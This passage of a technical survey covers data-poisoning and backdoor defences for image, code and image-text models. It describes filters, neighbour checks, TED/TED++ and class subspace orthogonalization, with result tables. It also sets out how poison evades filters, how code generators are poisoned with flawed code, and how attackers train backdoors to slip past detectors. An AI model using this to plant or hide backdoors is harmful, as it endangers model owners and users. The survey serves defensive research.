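The defence was much weaker when the defender computed the means from the poisoned data. Adding 30% poison raised the error from about 1% to 40% on the digits and from about 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose 30% of the samples labelled "bird" are poison at (4, 4). The poison fails both filters when measured from the true bird prototype, with a distance of 4 and a slab value of 16. But it pulls the mean of the "bird" samples from (0, 4) to (1.2, 4). The distance falls to 2.8, and the line between the classes rotates, which lowers the slab value to 7.8, so the poison passes both filters. If it made up only 3% of the class, the mean would move to (0.12, 4) and the poison would still fail both.

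A defender with a clean reference set can avoid this shift by computing the means from that set alone. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) describes both filters with means computed this way. Even with accurate means, the filters miss poison that stays inside their limits, as happened with the film reviews.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extended this result to five filters, including the sphere and the slab. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of every class. Adding 3% poison that stayed within the filters' limits raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. This little poison hardly moves the class means, and the attack did not need to move them. Filters that look for isolated points failed because poisoned points placed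 close together make one another look normal. The attacks were on linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, so the results show what is possible in a bad case. Older attacks that ignored the filters did not get past them.

Poisoned samples can also be detectable because they lie unusually close together. In an attack called Beta Poisoning, they form a tight group near the mean of the opposite class. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, flagged samples that were unusually near their neighbours, and separately tested a threshold on distances to class means. Both checks scored perfectly on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but they were designed after studying this attack's output. The usual rule flags samples that are far from their neighbours, so a defender who doesn't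 know the attack can't tell whether to remove the isolated points or the crowded ones.

### Correct labels among the wrong neighbours

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. The attacker alters a few photographs of frogs so that their activations lie close to the aeroplane's, but keeps the changes small enough that people still see frogs. Training then moves the boundary between the two classes so that these altered photographs fall on the frog side, and the aeroplane ends up on that side too.

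The altered frogs have correct labels but are surrounded by aeroplanes in activation space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this to find them:

1. Record the activation of every training sample at the last hidden layer.
2. For each sample, find the k other samples with the nearest activations.
3. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
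4. Remove the sample if its own label is a different one.

If there are n poisoned frogs, at most n − 1 of each one's k nearest neighbours can also be poisoned. When k is greater than 2n, these are a minority, so the majority label comes from the surrounding aeroplanes.

Peri and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. Feature collision moves each poisoned image toward the target, and convex polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images.

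| Attack | Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Feature collision | Distance from class mean | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class mean | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

The distance filter is the sphere filter applied to activations. It missed half of the poisoned images in the feature-collision attack. It did better against the convex polytope attack, partly because it used a stricter setting, which also removed nine times as large a share of the clean images. After filtering with Deep k-NN, neither attack succeeded in any trial.

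The best value of k was between one and two times the number of samples per class. If k is too small, a tight group of poisoned images can fill its own neighbourhood. If k is too large, the neighbourhood extends into other classes, and the method removes many clean images. Protection also weakened when the target's true class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others. Duplicating that class's images until it matched the others in size restored protection almost completely.

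*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that when poisoned images outnumber the clean images of the target's true class, they usually form the majority in the vote and pass undetected. The check is also less effective if the target belongs to none of the training classes, because the poison then has no large group of clean neighbours.

### A harder test of the neighbour check

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) retested Deep k-NN with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They also proposed SAGE, a method for a defender who has already confirmed a few poisoned images. It uses a network trained on other data to compare each training image with two confirmed poisoned images and 20 clean ones. SAGE scores each training image by averaging the labels of these references (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), giving more weight to references with higher cosine similarity to the image. It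 removes images that score at least 0.5.

The table gives averages over 20 poisoned datasets for a medium-strength alteration. Gradient matching chooses alterations that affect training in a similar way to relabelling the target.

| Attack | Success without defence | Poison found by Deep k-NN | Success after Deep k-NN | Poison found by SAGE | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 85 of 500 | 10% | 497 of 500 | 0% |
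| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 176 of 500 | 0% | 496 of 500 | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 39 of 500 | 10% | 480 of 500 | 5% |

Deep k-NN found far less of the poison in the newer test than in the original study. One likely reason is that Peri and colleagues counted only sets of poisoned images that had produced a successful attack, and such images probably lay close to the target. In the newer test, feature collision mostly failed even without a defence, which suggests that many altered images had stayed near their own class, where the neighbour check has nothing to detect.

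The bullseye polytope result suggests that a filter doesn't need to find most of the poison if it removes the images nearest the target. The gradient-matching result is harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 225 images in total, 0.5% of the data, yet test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy that much, so the defended models were probably trained differently, and that difference may also have weakened the attack.

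SAGE's main requirement is two confirmed poisoned images, which can be hard to find by eye. Han and colleagues cite an inspection test in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this kind. SAGE also removed 270 to 510 clean images from each CIFAR-10 dataset and found only 126 of 250 poisoned images on Tiny-ImageNet.

A defender can instead protect the inputs that are easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean CIFAR-10 models and scored each test image by how often the models classified it correctly during training. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on the images with the lowest scores and 47.28% on those with the highest. A defender could check the low-scoring images by hand or run them through a second model. The scores did not predict vulnerability consistently on Tiny-ImageNet, and computing them requires clean training data.

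### Poisoned code generators

A code generator writes a program from a description in ordinary language. An attacker can poison its training data by replacing safe code with code that does the same job but has a security flaw, leaving the description unchanged. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested whether activation clustering and spectral signatures could find such examples, using three small models (CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5) and poisoning rates from 5% to 20%.

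The results use the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned. A perfect detector scores 1. The best scores all came at a 20% poisoning rate:

| Method | Best F1 | Share of samples flagged when the data were clean |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.34 | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0.40 | 1% to 61%, depending on the model and variant |
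| Static analysis | 0.70 | 8% |

At that rate, flagging every sample would give an F1 of 0.33, so the spectral method was almost useless. On CodeBERT, only 3% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, while a random selection would have contained 20%. Static analysis, which searches the code for known unsafe patterns and does not use activations, did best. But its F1 fell to 0.40 at a 5% poisoning rate, where it found 35 of 60 poisoned samples and falsely flagged 80 clean ones.

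The spectral result is weak evidence about whether the models represent safe and unsafe code differently, because Improta took the activations from the encoder, which reads the description. The attack changes only the code, so a description gives the same encoder activation whether its paired code is safe or not. A fairer test would use activations recorded while the model processes the code. Code generation also has no class labels, so a detector has to compare each sample with a whole training set of very different tasks.

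### A hidden class inside a known one

If a classifier has nine classes that include "bird" but not "frog", an attacker can add ordinary photographs of frogs to its training set and label them "bird". The model then learns to classify frogs as birds, but a test set drawn from the nine classes won't reveal this because it contains no frogs. Yang, Miller and Kesidis introduced this attack in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (June 2026). They suggest that it could defeat an access control system or make a model classify a foe as a friend.

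They built 90 attacked models on CIFAR-10 and 90 on a ten-class subset of Tiny-ImageNet, one for every pairing of a hidden class with a target class. The CIFAR-10 models assigned 93.4% of hidden-class test images to the target class, and the Tiny-ImageNet models assigned 77.2%. Accuracy on the known classes was 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 93.5% and 74.0% for clean models. Some of these misclassifications would occur without poisoning, because a clean model that was never trained on trucks must still give a truck one of its known labels, and that label may well be "car". The poisoning was also heavy, with the hidden class supplying half of the images in the target class.

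The frogs may form their own cluster among the birds, so a defender with the training data could look for it. But a cluster alone does not prove poisoning, since penguins might form one too. Yang and colleagues instead designed a detector for a defender who has only the model and 30 clean images per known class. It adapts class subspace orthogonalization, a method developed for finding backdoors, and works in four steps:

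1. For each known class k, learn which parts of the activation the model relies on to recognise it, and average those parts over the clean images to get μₖ.
2. Start from 64 random images and adjust each one to make L(z) = (1/K) Σ max(0, cos(a(z), μₖ)) + βH(z) as small as possible. K is the number of known classes, H(z) measures how uncertain the model is about image z, and β sets the weight of that uncertainty.
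3. Among the images that the model classifies confidently, find the one whose average cosine with the known classes is lowest.
4. If that cosine is below a threshold, report an attack and name the predicted class as the target.

A clean model should not confidently label an image that resembles no known class. But the attacked model can confidently label a frog-like image "bird" even when the image looks unlike a typical bird.

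The detector's AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on Tiny-ImageNet. Neural Cleanse scored 0.60 and 0.36, and MM-BD, another backdoor detector, scored 0.58 and 0.60. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target class, which helps explain why one score fell below 0.5. Each dataset had only ten clean models, so the false positive rate remains uncertain.

### Image and text pairs

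Models that learn from captioned images have no fixed classes, but a poisoned pair can still have inconsistent neighbours. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, look for this inconsistency before any training on the suspect data. They compute the image and text vectors with CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images, so the method does not use the activations of the model under attack. One of its six measures is

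S(i) = (1/k) Σ cos(text i, text j)

where the sum covers the k = 10 images nearest to image i. If a picture of a dog has a caption about a cat, its nearest images mostly have captions about dogs, and S(i) is low. A second measure reverses the roles of image and text. Two more compare the neighbourhoods in other ways, and the last two look for phrases that recur across the data or that make a caption fit its neighbours badly.

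TraceGuard combines these measures into five rankings and counts how many place each pair in the top 10%. It uses the counts to choose a cut-off, then refines the selection by looking for shared phrases or sharp drops in the scores. The defender does not have to supply a poisoning rate.

Across 19 attacks, some with triggers and some without, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter, VDC, removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. TraceGuard removed all the poison from Shadowcast and MP-Nav, two attacks that change how a model interprets a concept without using a trigger. A filter that measures only how well each image matches its own caption found none of it. Filtering the MP-Nav data lowered performance on clean data by 14 points.

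Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without filtering. When Li and colleagues removed all of the poison in a separate test, the success rate fell to 1.55%. TraceGuard also missed the poison in the BadCLIP++ attack at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. On data with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of pairs from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources, so a defender cannot treat a removed pair as evidence of an attack.

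## Screening inputs while the model is in use

When a deployed model labels an image "bird", a detector can compare the image's activation with those of clean birds. If the image is actually a ship with a trigger, its activation differs from theirs at only some layers. A defender who has never seen a triggered input cannot find those layers by trial and error. Layer-wise feature analysis uses clean images to choose three layers, while Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) and its successor, TED++, follow each input through all the layers. An operator can reject the flagged inputs or pass them to a repair method such as FIRE.

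### Choosing three layers from clean images

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li introduced the first method in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, which won the best-paper award at the PAKDD conference in 2023. An extended abstract with the same main results appeared at IJCAI in 2024.

The researchers began with backdoored classifiers whose triggers they knew. At every layer, they measured the average cosine similarity between the target class's prototype and clean members of the class, then did the same for triggered inputs. In the second half of the network, the clean members approached the prototype first, and the triggered inputs followed a few layers later. The gap between the two averages was widest at what the paper calls the critical layer.

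A defender without triggered inputs cannot measure this gap, but can find the layer where clean members approach their prototype most sharply, which Jebreel and colleagues call the layer of interest. In their tests, the critical layer was this layer or one of the two before it, except for the WaNet attack on traffic signs with MobileNetV2, a compact network.

The defender prepares the detector once, repeating these steps for every class c:

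1. Compute the class prototype at each layer in the second half of the network.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between each clean sample of the class and the prototype at each of these layers, and average the results layer by layer.
3. Find the layer k at which the average rises most from the layer before. This is the layer of interest.
4. For each clean sample, add up its cosines at layers k − 2, k − 1 and k. Record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these sums.

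When an input x arrives and the model assigns it to class c, the detector computes the same sum,

S(x) = cos(aₖ₋₂(x), Pₖ₋₂) + cos(aₖ₋₁(x), Pₖ₋₁) + cos(aₖ(x), Pₖ)

where Pₖ is the prototype of class c at layer k. It flags the input if S(x) < μ − τσ. The paper sets τ to 2.5.

### One decision, with illustrative numbers

Suppose the sums for clean bird images average 2.85, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The cut-off is 2.85 − 2.5 × 0.04 = 2.75. The model labels a new image "bird", and its cosines with the bird prototypes at the three layers are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.86. They add up to 2.67, so the detector flags the image.

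This image is 4.5 standard deviations below the average for clean birds, even though its cosines are all at least 0.86. If clean birds varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the cut-off would be 2.65 and the same image would pass. Attacks are therefore harder to detect in a more varied class.

If clean sums followed a bell curve, this cut-off would flag about 0.6% of clean inputs. The measured rates were higher, at 1.34% on CIFAR-10 and 5.92% on German traffic signs. One likely reason is that a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the sums cluster near their maximum and have a longer tail below. Another is that the method computes μ and σ from the images that define the prototype, which lie closer to it than new images do. This bias is larger with fewer images, and the traffic-sign detector had about 29 clean images per class on average, compared with 100 for the CIFAR-10 detector.

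Raising τ reduces false positives but lets more triggered images through. Against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues caught 99.76% of triggered images with a false positive rate of 3.89% at τ = 2, and 95.99% with a false positive rate of 0.40% at τ = 3.

### Results by attack

The main tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNetV2 on a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. The poisoning rate was 10% for WaNet and Input-Aware, and 5% for the other attacks. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

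| Attack | CIFAR-10, layer-wise | CIFAR-10, activation clustering | Traffic signs, layer-wise | Traffic signs, activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.38% / 1.35% | 99.52% / 31.14% | 99.99% / 6.23% | 0.30% / 8.84% |
| Blended | 100% / 1.59% | 100% / 30.69% | 100% / 6.72% | 0.00% / 5.67% |
| Label-consistent | 100% / 1.20% | 100% / 31.16% | 100% / 5.95% | 4.83% / 5.42% |
| WaNet | 91.04% / 1.48% | 99.18% / 32.44% | 100% / 6.49% | 0.42% / 25.87% |
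| ISSBA | 98.97% / 1.17% | 99.94% / 34.22% | 100% / 5.43% | 99.06% / 17.48% |
| Input-Aware | 99.12% / 1.26% | 82.99% / 31.32% | 100% / 4.67% | 43.85% / 10.73% |
| Average | 98.09% / 1.34% | 96.94% / 31.83% | 100% / 5.92% | 24.74% / 12.34% |

The detector had a perfect true positive rate on traffic signs, but it also flagged about one clean sign in 17. Where attacks are rare, most alarms at that rate would be false.

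The poisoning rate hardly affected detection. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the true positive rate stayed between 99.3% and 99.9% at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. This is an advantage of computing the prototypes only from trusted images.

Direction was also more informative than distance. When Jebreel and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the true positive rate against the Input-Aware attack fell from 99.12% to 53.13% at τ = 2.5.

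### Why the last feature layer can fail

Activation clustering's average detection rate fell from 96.94% on CIFAR-10 to 24.74% on traffic signs. Even on CIFAR-10 it worked poorly, because it flagged nearly a third of the clean images. The two tests used different networks as well as different datasets, so the averages alone do not show what caused the drop.

A smaller experiment isolates the cause for BadNets. Jebreel and colleagues kept the same traffic-sign network and changed only the layers from which three detectors took their activations:

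| Detector | Last feature layer | Layers chosen from clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.30% / 8.84% | 96.32% / 7.67% |
| SCAn | 46.05% / 2.57% | 86.19% / 1.96% |
| Layer-wise feature analysis | 1.31% / 4.93% | 99.99% / 6.23% |

Clustering worked well once it had activations from a better layer, and the prototype method was almost useless at the last feature layer. In this network, triggered signs and clean members of the target class had similar activations by that layer. A detector that uses only the last feature layer needs the two groups to still differ there, and whether they do depends on the attack and the network. Clustering caught 99.06% of ISSBA signs from the same layer.

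On CIFAR-10, the range of useful layers can be narrow. Against WaNet, the prototype method caught 68.82% of triggered images at layer 7, 98.08% at layer 8, 59.82% at layer 9 and none at layer 10, which appears to be the output layer. Its rule chose layer 9 as the layer of interest and so summed over layers 7, 8 and 9, which gave 91.04%. This was worse than layer 8 alone, but a defender could not have known that layer 8 was best. Against Input-Aware, the sum did almost as well as the best single layer, with 99.12% compared with 99.65%.

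An attacker who controls training can try to evade detection by moving triggered activations closer to the target prototype. Jebreel and colleagues tested this by training BadNets models with an extra penalty on the angle between the two. With 90% of the weight on the penalty, their detector still caught 94.20% of triggered images, while activation clustering caught 26.22% and SCAn caught none. At 91%, their detector caught only 24.20%, but the model's clean accuracy also fell from 90.33% to 79.97%, which an owner would probably notice. Such a sharp drop between two nearly equal settings suggests that training became unstable. A better-designed attack might still evade the detector without reducing the model's accuracy.

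### TED: ranks along the whole path

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced TED in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. They reasoned that a triggered ship must resemble other ships in early layers and birds in the last ones, so its path through the network should look different from a bird's even if no single layer separates the two. TED describes the path with one number per layer:

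1. Collect m clean reference samples from each class and record their activations at every chosen layer.
2. Run the input through the model and note the predicted class.
3. At each layer, sort all the reference samples by their distance from the input.
4. Record the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the predicted class.
5. Compare the resulting list of ranks with the lists for clean samples, and flag the input if it is an outlier.

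With ten classes and 20 reference images per class, the sorting covers 200 images. If the order were random, the nearest bird would rank about tenth on average. A clean bird might produce the ranks 8, 3, 1, 1, 1 at five successive layers. A triggered ship labelled "bird" might produce 11, 26, 30, 4, 1, because ships and other vehicles are closer to it than any bird until late in the network. (These ranks are illustrative.)

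Ranks make the layers comparable. A distance of 5 may be large at one layer and small at another with more neurons, but a rank of 30 out of 200 means the same at both. In the last step, TED uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the rank lists of clean samples usually vary. It gives a high score to any list that does not fit this pattern, and by default sets the threshold so that 5% of the clean samples score above it.

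Mo and colleagues tested TED mainly against their own attack, SSDT. Its trigger works only on images from one source class, as in TaCT, and a second network generates a different trigger for each image, as in Input-Aware. The table compares TED with the strongest competing method reported in the paper for each attack. Beatrix, one of the competing methods, looks for unusual correlations between the channels of a layer.

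| Attack | Measure | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDT | True / false positive rate | TED 100% / 5.50%; Beatrix 90.00% / 4.15% | TED 100% / 4.59%; Beatrix 100% / 4.10% |
| Input-Aware | True positive rate | TED 91.60%; Beatrix 99.00% | TED 98.00%; Beatrix 99.80% |
| TaCT | False positive rate when 95% of triggered images are caught | TED 0.75%; SCAn 0.47% | TED 0%; SCAn 0.32% |
| Composite | True positive rate at 5% false positives | TED 94.73%; Beatrix 92.11% | Not tested |

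TED did clearly better than its rivals only against SSDT on CIFAR-10. The TED paper's case against Beatrix relies largely on images from other classes that carry an SSDT trigger but still get the correct label. Beatrix flagged 46.65% of these images on CIFAR-10, while TED flagged 4.00%. Mo and colleagues count these flags as false positives, but an operator may well want to know that someone is submitting images with triggers.

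At its default threshold, TED flags about 5% of inputs even when the model has no backdoor. With a stricter threshold of four standard deviations from the mean, it flagged 0.7% of inputs on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model and still caught 92.4% of SSDT images on the backdoored one. On a text classifier based on the language model BERT, TED caught 92% to 95% of triggered messages but also flagged 19% to 21% of clean ones.

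TED may work without using every layer. When Mo and colleagues used a random subset of the convolutional layers, accuracy mostly stayed above 90%, even with only a quarter of them. The choice of layers mattered more in a network with only four layers. Against the composite attack, the AUROC was 0.74 with the convolutional layers alone and 0.98 when TED also used the outputs of the other layers.

### TED++: ranks with a limit on distance

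A rank shows which reference sample is nearest but not how near it is. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, suppose clean birds lie within 1 unit of (0, 4), clean ships lie within 1 unit of (4, 0), and a trigger sends a ship to (0, 9). The triggered ship is at least 4 units from every clean bird, although no two clean birds are more than 2 units apart. It is even farther from the clean ships, so its nearest reference sample is a bird, and TED assigns it rank 1, the same as a typical bird.

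Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this problem in real networks and proposed a correction in *TED++*. They treat the clean activations of a class as a curved surface surrounded by a tube whose thickness matches the normal spread of the class. In a CIFAR-10 model with a TrojanNN backdoor, triggered images left the tube in the middle layers, often while still having rank 1, and came close to the clean images again at the end of the network. Activation space has many dimensions and the clean data fill little of it, so an input can easily leave the surface and still be closest to the right class.

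TED++ adds one check at each layer:

1. Find v, the nearest reference sample of the predicted class.
2. Set a radius, equal to the largest distance between v and its closest neighbours. The number of neighbours is a fraction β of the m samples per class, usually half, rounded up.
3. If the input is farther from v than this radius, replace its rank with the worst possible one, which is the total number of reference samples. Otherwise keep the ordinary rank.

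With 200 reference images, the ship at (0, 9) would get rank 200 instead of 1. TED++ then fits a PCA model to the lists of ranks for the clean samples. If R is the list for a new input and the columns of U are the main directions of variation among the clean lists, the score is

e = ‖R − U Uᵀ R‖²

This is the part of the list that the normal variation cannot reproduce. The detector flags the input if e exceeds a threshold set on the clean samples.

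The paper describes the radius in more than one way. Its formula uses the distances among the input's own nearest reference samples. With two samples per class and β = 0.5, only one sample is left and the radius is zero, so every input would get the worst rank. The version above comes from the paper's discussion of β and works with two samples, so it is probably closer to what the experiments used.

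### Results with very few clean samples

Le and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-18 against nine attacks, and reduced the number of clean samples per class from 20 to 2. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Clean samples per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | Traffic signs, TED | Traffic signs, TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
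| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

The distance limit helps on average, and it helps most when clean data are scarce. On Tiny-ImageNet with five samples per class, TED++ averaged 0.892 across four attacks, compared with about 0.69 for TED.

The results behind these averages differ widely between attacks. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 with five clean samples per class. It includes IBD-PSC, a method that amplifies the network's internal values and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend are attacks designed to mix the activations of poisoned and clean samples.

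| Attack | TED | TED++ | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Blended | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.995 |
| Ada-Patch | 0.864 | 0.996 | 0.886 |
| Ada-Blend | 0.623 | 0.931 | 0.859 |
| WaNet | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.974 |
| TrojanNN | 0.629 | 0.942 | 0.965 |
| Input-Aware | 0.815 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| TaCT | 0.686 | 1.000 | 0.834 |
| SSDT | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.485 |

TED++ improved on TED most against TrojanNN, TaCT and Ada-Blend, and did worse against Blended and WaNet. IBD-PSC matched or beat TED++ against the more conventional attacks but did no better than guessing against SSDT. The results for Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend suggest that attacks that hide poison at the last layer may leave it detectable at earlier ones.

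Small differences in this table mean little. In the comparison of sample sizes, every CIFAR-10 score for TED and TED++ is an exact multiple of 0.0004, as it would be with 50 clean and 50 triggered test images. With so few images, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02.

AUROC also measures only how well a method ranks inputs, but a deployed detector needs a threshold. Two clean samples in each of ten classes give 20 lists of ranks, so a threshold meant to reject 5% of them depends on a single sample. Good ranking with two samples per class therefore does not show that a defender could use them to set a reliable threshold.

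When the predicted class has no clean samples, TED++ replaces it with the most confident prediction among the classes that do. When 40% of the classes were missing and the others had five samples each, the average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.958 to 0.869 on traffic signs. If the missing class is the attacker's target, the replacement for a ship image containing the trigger could be "ship", and its path might then look normal. Le and colleagues do not report this case separately.

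### Three layers or the whole path

Neither Mo et al. nor Le et al. included layer-wise feature analysis in their comparisons, so the approaches can only be compared across different experiments.

| | Layer-wise feature analysis | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers used per input | 3 | All convolutional layers by default | All the layers considered |
| What the defender stores | Prototypes, with a mean and standard deviation per class | Activations of every reference sample at every layer | The same as TED |
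| Clean samples per class in the main CIFAR-10 test | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Attacks limited to one source class | Not tested | TaCT, composite, SSDT | TaCT, SSDT |
| Weakest CIFAR-10 result in that test | WaNet (91.04% true positive rate) | Input-Aware (91.60% true positive rate) | WaNet (AUROC 0.917) |

Layer-wise feature analysis needs the least computation. The model already computes the activations to classify the input, so the detector only has to calculate three cosines. With 200 reference images and 17 convolutional layers, TED calculates 3,400 distances per input. It also needs more memory. An early layer of a ResNet-18 turns a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 numbers, so storing that layer's activations for 200 reference images takes about 52 megabytes, unless the defender pools them. TED++ can work with fewer images, and with five per class its running time was comparable to that of existing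 detectors. Le and colleagues warn that the method could still need a lot of computation for very deep networks.

The data requirements are less clear than the table suggests, because Jebreel and colleagues did not test how few clean images their method needs. A prototype can be fairly accurate with ten images, but the threshold also depends on a standard deviation, which is harder to estimate. TED and TED++ have published results for two and five samples per class, and TED++ did better on average.

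Using the whole path makes a detector less dependent on finding the right layer and has worked better against attacks limited to one source class, but it also includes layers that contain only noise. TED gives every layer equal weight and fits one outlier detector to all classes, although the normal path for a cat may differ from that for a truck. *TED-LaST* (2025), which shares authors with both papers, notes that attackers can exploit TED by distorting these paths. TED-LaST fits a separate detector for each class and weights some layers more than others.

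TED has also done worse in later tests than in the original ones, where Mo and colleagues caught 95% of TaCT images on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate below 1%. Le and colleagues used a deeper network and the same number of clean images, and measured an AUROC of 0.743. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) found that TED performed poorly in most settings against a backdoor that an attacker plants while compressing a model.

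For an image classifier with about 30 or more clean samples per class, layer-wise feature analysis is a reasonable first check because it adds almost no delay. TED++ is the better choice when clean samples are scarce or when an attacker might limit the trigger to one source class. An operator able to run both could use the layer-wise check on every input and TED++ only on those whose sums are close to the cut-off. This would save time but miss any triggered input whose sum looks entirely normal.

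Models without a fixed list of classes need other comparisons. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* compares an image with several wordings of the same caption. A clean picture of a dog matches most of them, while a triggered image matches the attacker's exact caption but not its paraphrases. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which needs no clean reference set, masks an image patch by patch and records how the model's output vector changes. For a triggered image, the vector barely moves at first and then shifts abruptly. However, the model has to process many masked copies of each image.

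*DetectViT* (2026) avoids making copies of the input by measuring how much the attention heads of a vision transformer disagree, a signal that is strongest in the later layers. It was the fastest method in all four of its speed tests. A method that analyses blurred copies took up to 4.29 seconds per image, more than 300 times as long as *DetectViT*.

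## Finding the target class without any poisoned sample

Someone who downloads a trained image classifier may have only the model and a few clean images to check it with. If the model has a backdoor, one shift in activation space moves inputs from many classes into the target class, so that class should be unusually easy to reach. Detectors for this situation score each class by how easy it is to reach and look for an outlier.

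Three detectors measure this in different ways. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch or overlay that moves images of other classes into the candidate class. PT-RED searches for the smallest pixel change that does the same when added to images. MM-BD needs no clean images. It adjusts an artificial image to maximize the margin between the candidate class's score and the next-highest score, and an unusually large margin is suspicious.

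All three can mistake a naturally distinctive class for a target class. If frogs look very different from the other classes, even a clean model may produce an extreme score for "frog". In a backdoored model, a score like that can keep the real target from standing out.

### Removing a class's own features from its score

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) observe in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that the target class's score comes from both the trigger and the class's ordinary features, such as beaks and wings if the target is "bird". The scores of the other classes come only from their ordinary features, so they should drop sharply if the detector cannot use those features, while the target's score stays high.

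A linear classifier with made-up numbers shows the effect. The score of a class is w · a, where w is the class's weight vector and a is an activation of length 1, so the highest possible score is the length of w. The frog weights are (5, 0, 0), and clean frogs lie along the first axis. The bird weights are (0, 3, 2), where the 3 comes from clean birds and the 2 from the trigger. The highest possible scores are 5 for frog and about 3.6 for bird, so frog looks more suspicious. If a must also be at right angles to the clean activations of the class being tested, the highest scores fall to 0 for frog and 2 for bird.

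Features overlap in a deep network, so class subspace orthogonalization uses a penalty instead of a strict right angle:

1. For each class k, learn a mask vₖ with a number between 0 and 1 for every entry of the activation. The later layers should recognise clean images of the class from the masked activation, but not from what the mask leaves out.
2. For a candidate image z, compute Cₖ(z), the average of max(0, cos(a(z), vₖ ⊙ a(x))) over the clean images x of class k. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries.
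3. Run an existing detector with λCₖ(z) added to the quantity that it minimises, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Compare the new scores across classes.

For MM-BD, the quantity to minimise becomes

−[gₖ(z) − max gⱼ(z)] + λCₖ(z)

where gₖ is the model's score for class k and the maximum covers all other classes. (The latent-class detector described earlier uses the same idea.)

Yang and colleagues used ten clean images per class. To make detection hard, they poisoned only about as much data as each attack needed to work. For each attack, they trained ten models and tested each one five times. They counted a detection only if the method identified the right target class. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 before and after adding the penalty.

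| Models (poisoning rate) | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, wrongly flagged | 28% → 30% | 38% → 28% | 14% → 4% |
| BadNets (0.1%) | 90% → 100% | 0% → 54% | 82% → 92% |
| WaNet (5%) | 26% → 54% | 46% → 62% | 90% → 88% |
| Input-Aware (5%) | 44% → 74% | 4% → 12% | 76% → 84% |
| Label-consistent (5%) | 0% → 4% | 10% → 10% | 30% → 76% |
| BPP (1%) | 0% → 18% | 10% → 10% | 0% → 36% |

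The low poisoning rates explain many of the misses. At a 10% poisoning rate, MM-BD with the penalty detected 88% of BPP models and at least 96% of the models for each of WaNet, Input-Aware and the label-consistent attack.

The first row is the most direct test of the claim about distinctive classes. MM-BD's false alarm rate also fell from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Neural Cleanse improved on Tiny-ImageNet too, but it still flagged 72% of clean models, down from 90%. Each figure comes from only ten clean models, so a single model that is always flagged adds ten percentage points.

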